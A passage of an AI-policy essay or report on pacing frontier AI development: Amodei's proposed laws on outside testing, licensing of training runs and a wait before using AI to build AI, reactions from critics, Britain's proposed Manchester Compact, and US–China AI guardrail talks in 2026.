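A deal between governments can help by making each one's restraint conditional on the others'. As an invented example, suppose the United States and China would each have a 90% chance of continuing if the other made no promise, but only a 20% chance if both promised to stop. A deal would reduce the chance that at least one continues from 99% to 36%. In a case like this, an agreement between the two rivals could matter more than getting dozens of countries without frontier developers to sign.

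### Amodei's plan for pacing AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei opposes treating AI like cloning. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He wants developers to slow down enough to make their models safe, and proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators who work inside the companies with the same kind of access as employees. Banking has a precedent for such evaluators, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

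The plan would also give government the power to block a training run, even for a model the company never intended to release. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls this "something close to a license to train". Amodei would rather block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching safeguards than cap compute. This targets the danger more directly, but it would be harder to use in an agreement between rivals, because a foreign government can estimate how many chips a data centre holds but needs the developer's cooperation to test a secret model.

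Another proposed rule would make companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Voluntary rules are not enough because a company that waits three months alone could lose its lead, while a law would make its American competitors wait too.

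Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The November plan would partly address this concern by giving an agency legal power over the companies. In an essay published the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on the most capable AI, but Parekh notes that the essay included no government role or means of enforcement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", though he supports several of the proposed rules.

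Amodei argues that the United States leads China by enough to take reasonable precautions and can use export controls to protect that lead. This argument is convincing for a delay of weeks or a few months. A much longer delay would need China's cooperation, which Amodei also wants the United States to seek.

### The Manchester Compact and the US–China talks

Britain is trying to bring in more countries. On November 30, 2026, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI goes wrong and intervene. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve good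 purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

The G20 is a sensible place to start because it includes the United States, China and the European Union. But the guardrails are so general that a government could accept all four and still let its companies train whatever they like. The failed cloning treaty suggests starting with the parts on which countries already agree, such as reporting incidents, and leaving disputed limits on training for later. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law, which could delay that law for a long time.

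The talks between the United States and China matter most, because those two countries have most of the leading developers. Progress in 2026 was slow. An earlier round of AI talks between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, ended with nothing signed (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. This could help each government learn of a dangerous failure in the other country before it led to a larger one, if officials were willing to report embarrassing news to a rival.

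BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. Nothing published suggests that either country promised to limit training. The new American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect the same day. Such controls increase the American lead, which makes a short American delay safer, but they also give China a reason to suspect that any joint limit is meant to keep it behind.

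China's openly released models are a further complication. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Beijing was courting other countries with open-source AI during the talks. Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither government can recall them. An agreement that limited only training would still let developers publish the weights of any model below the limit, making it available even to people who wanted to remove its safeguards.
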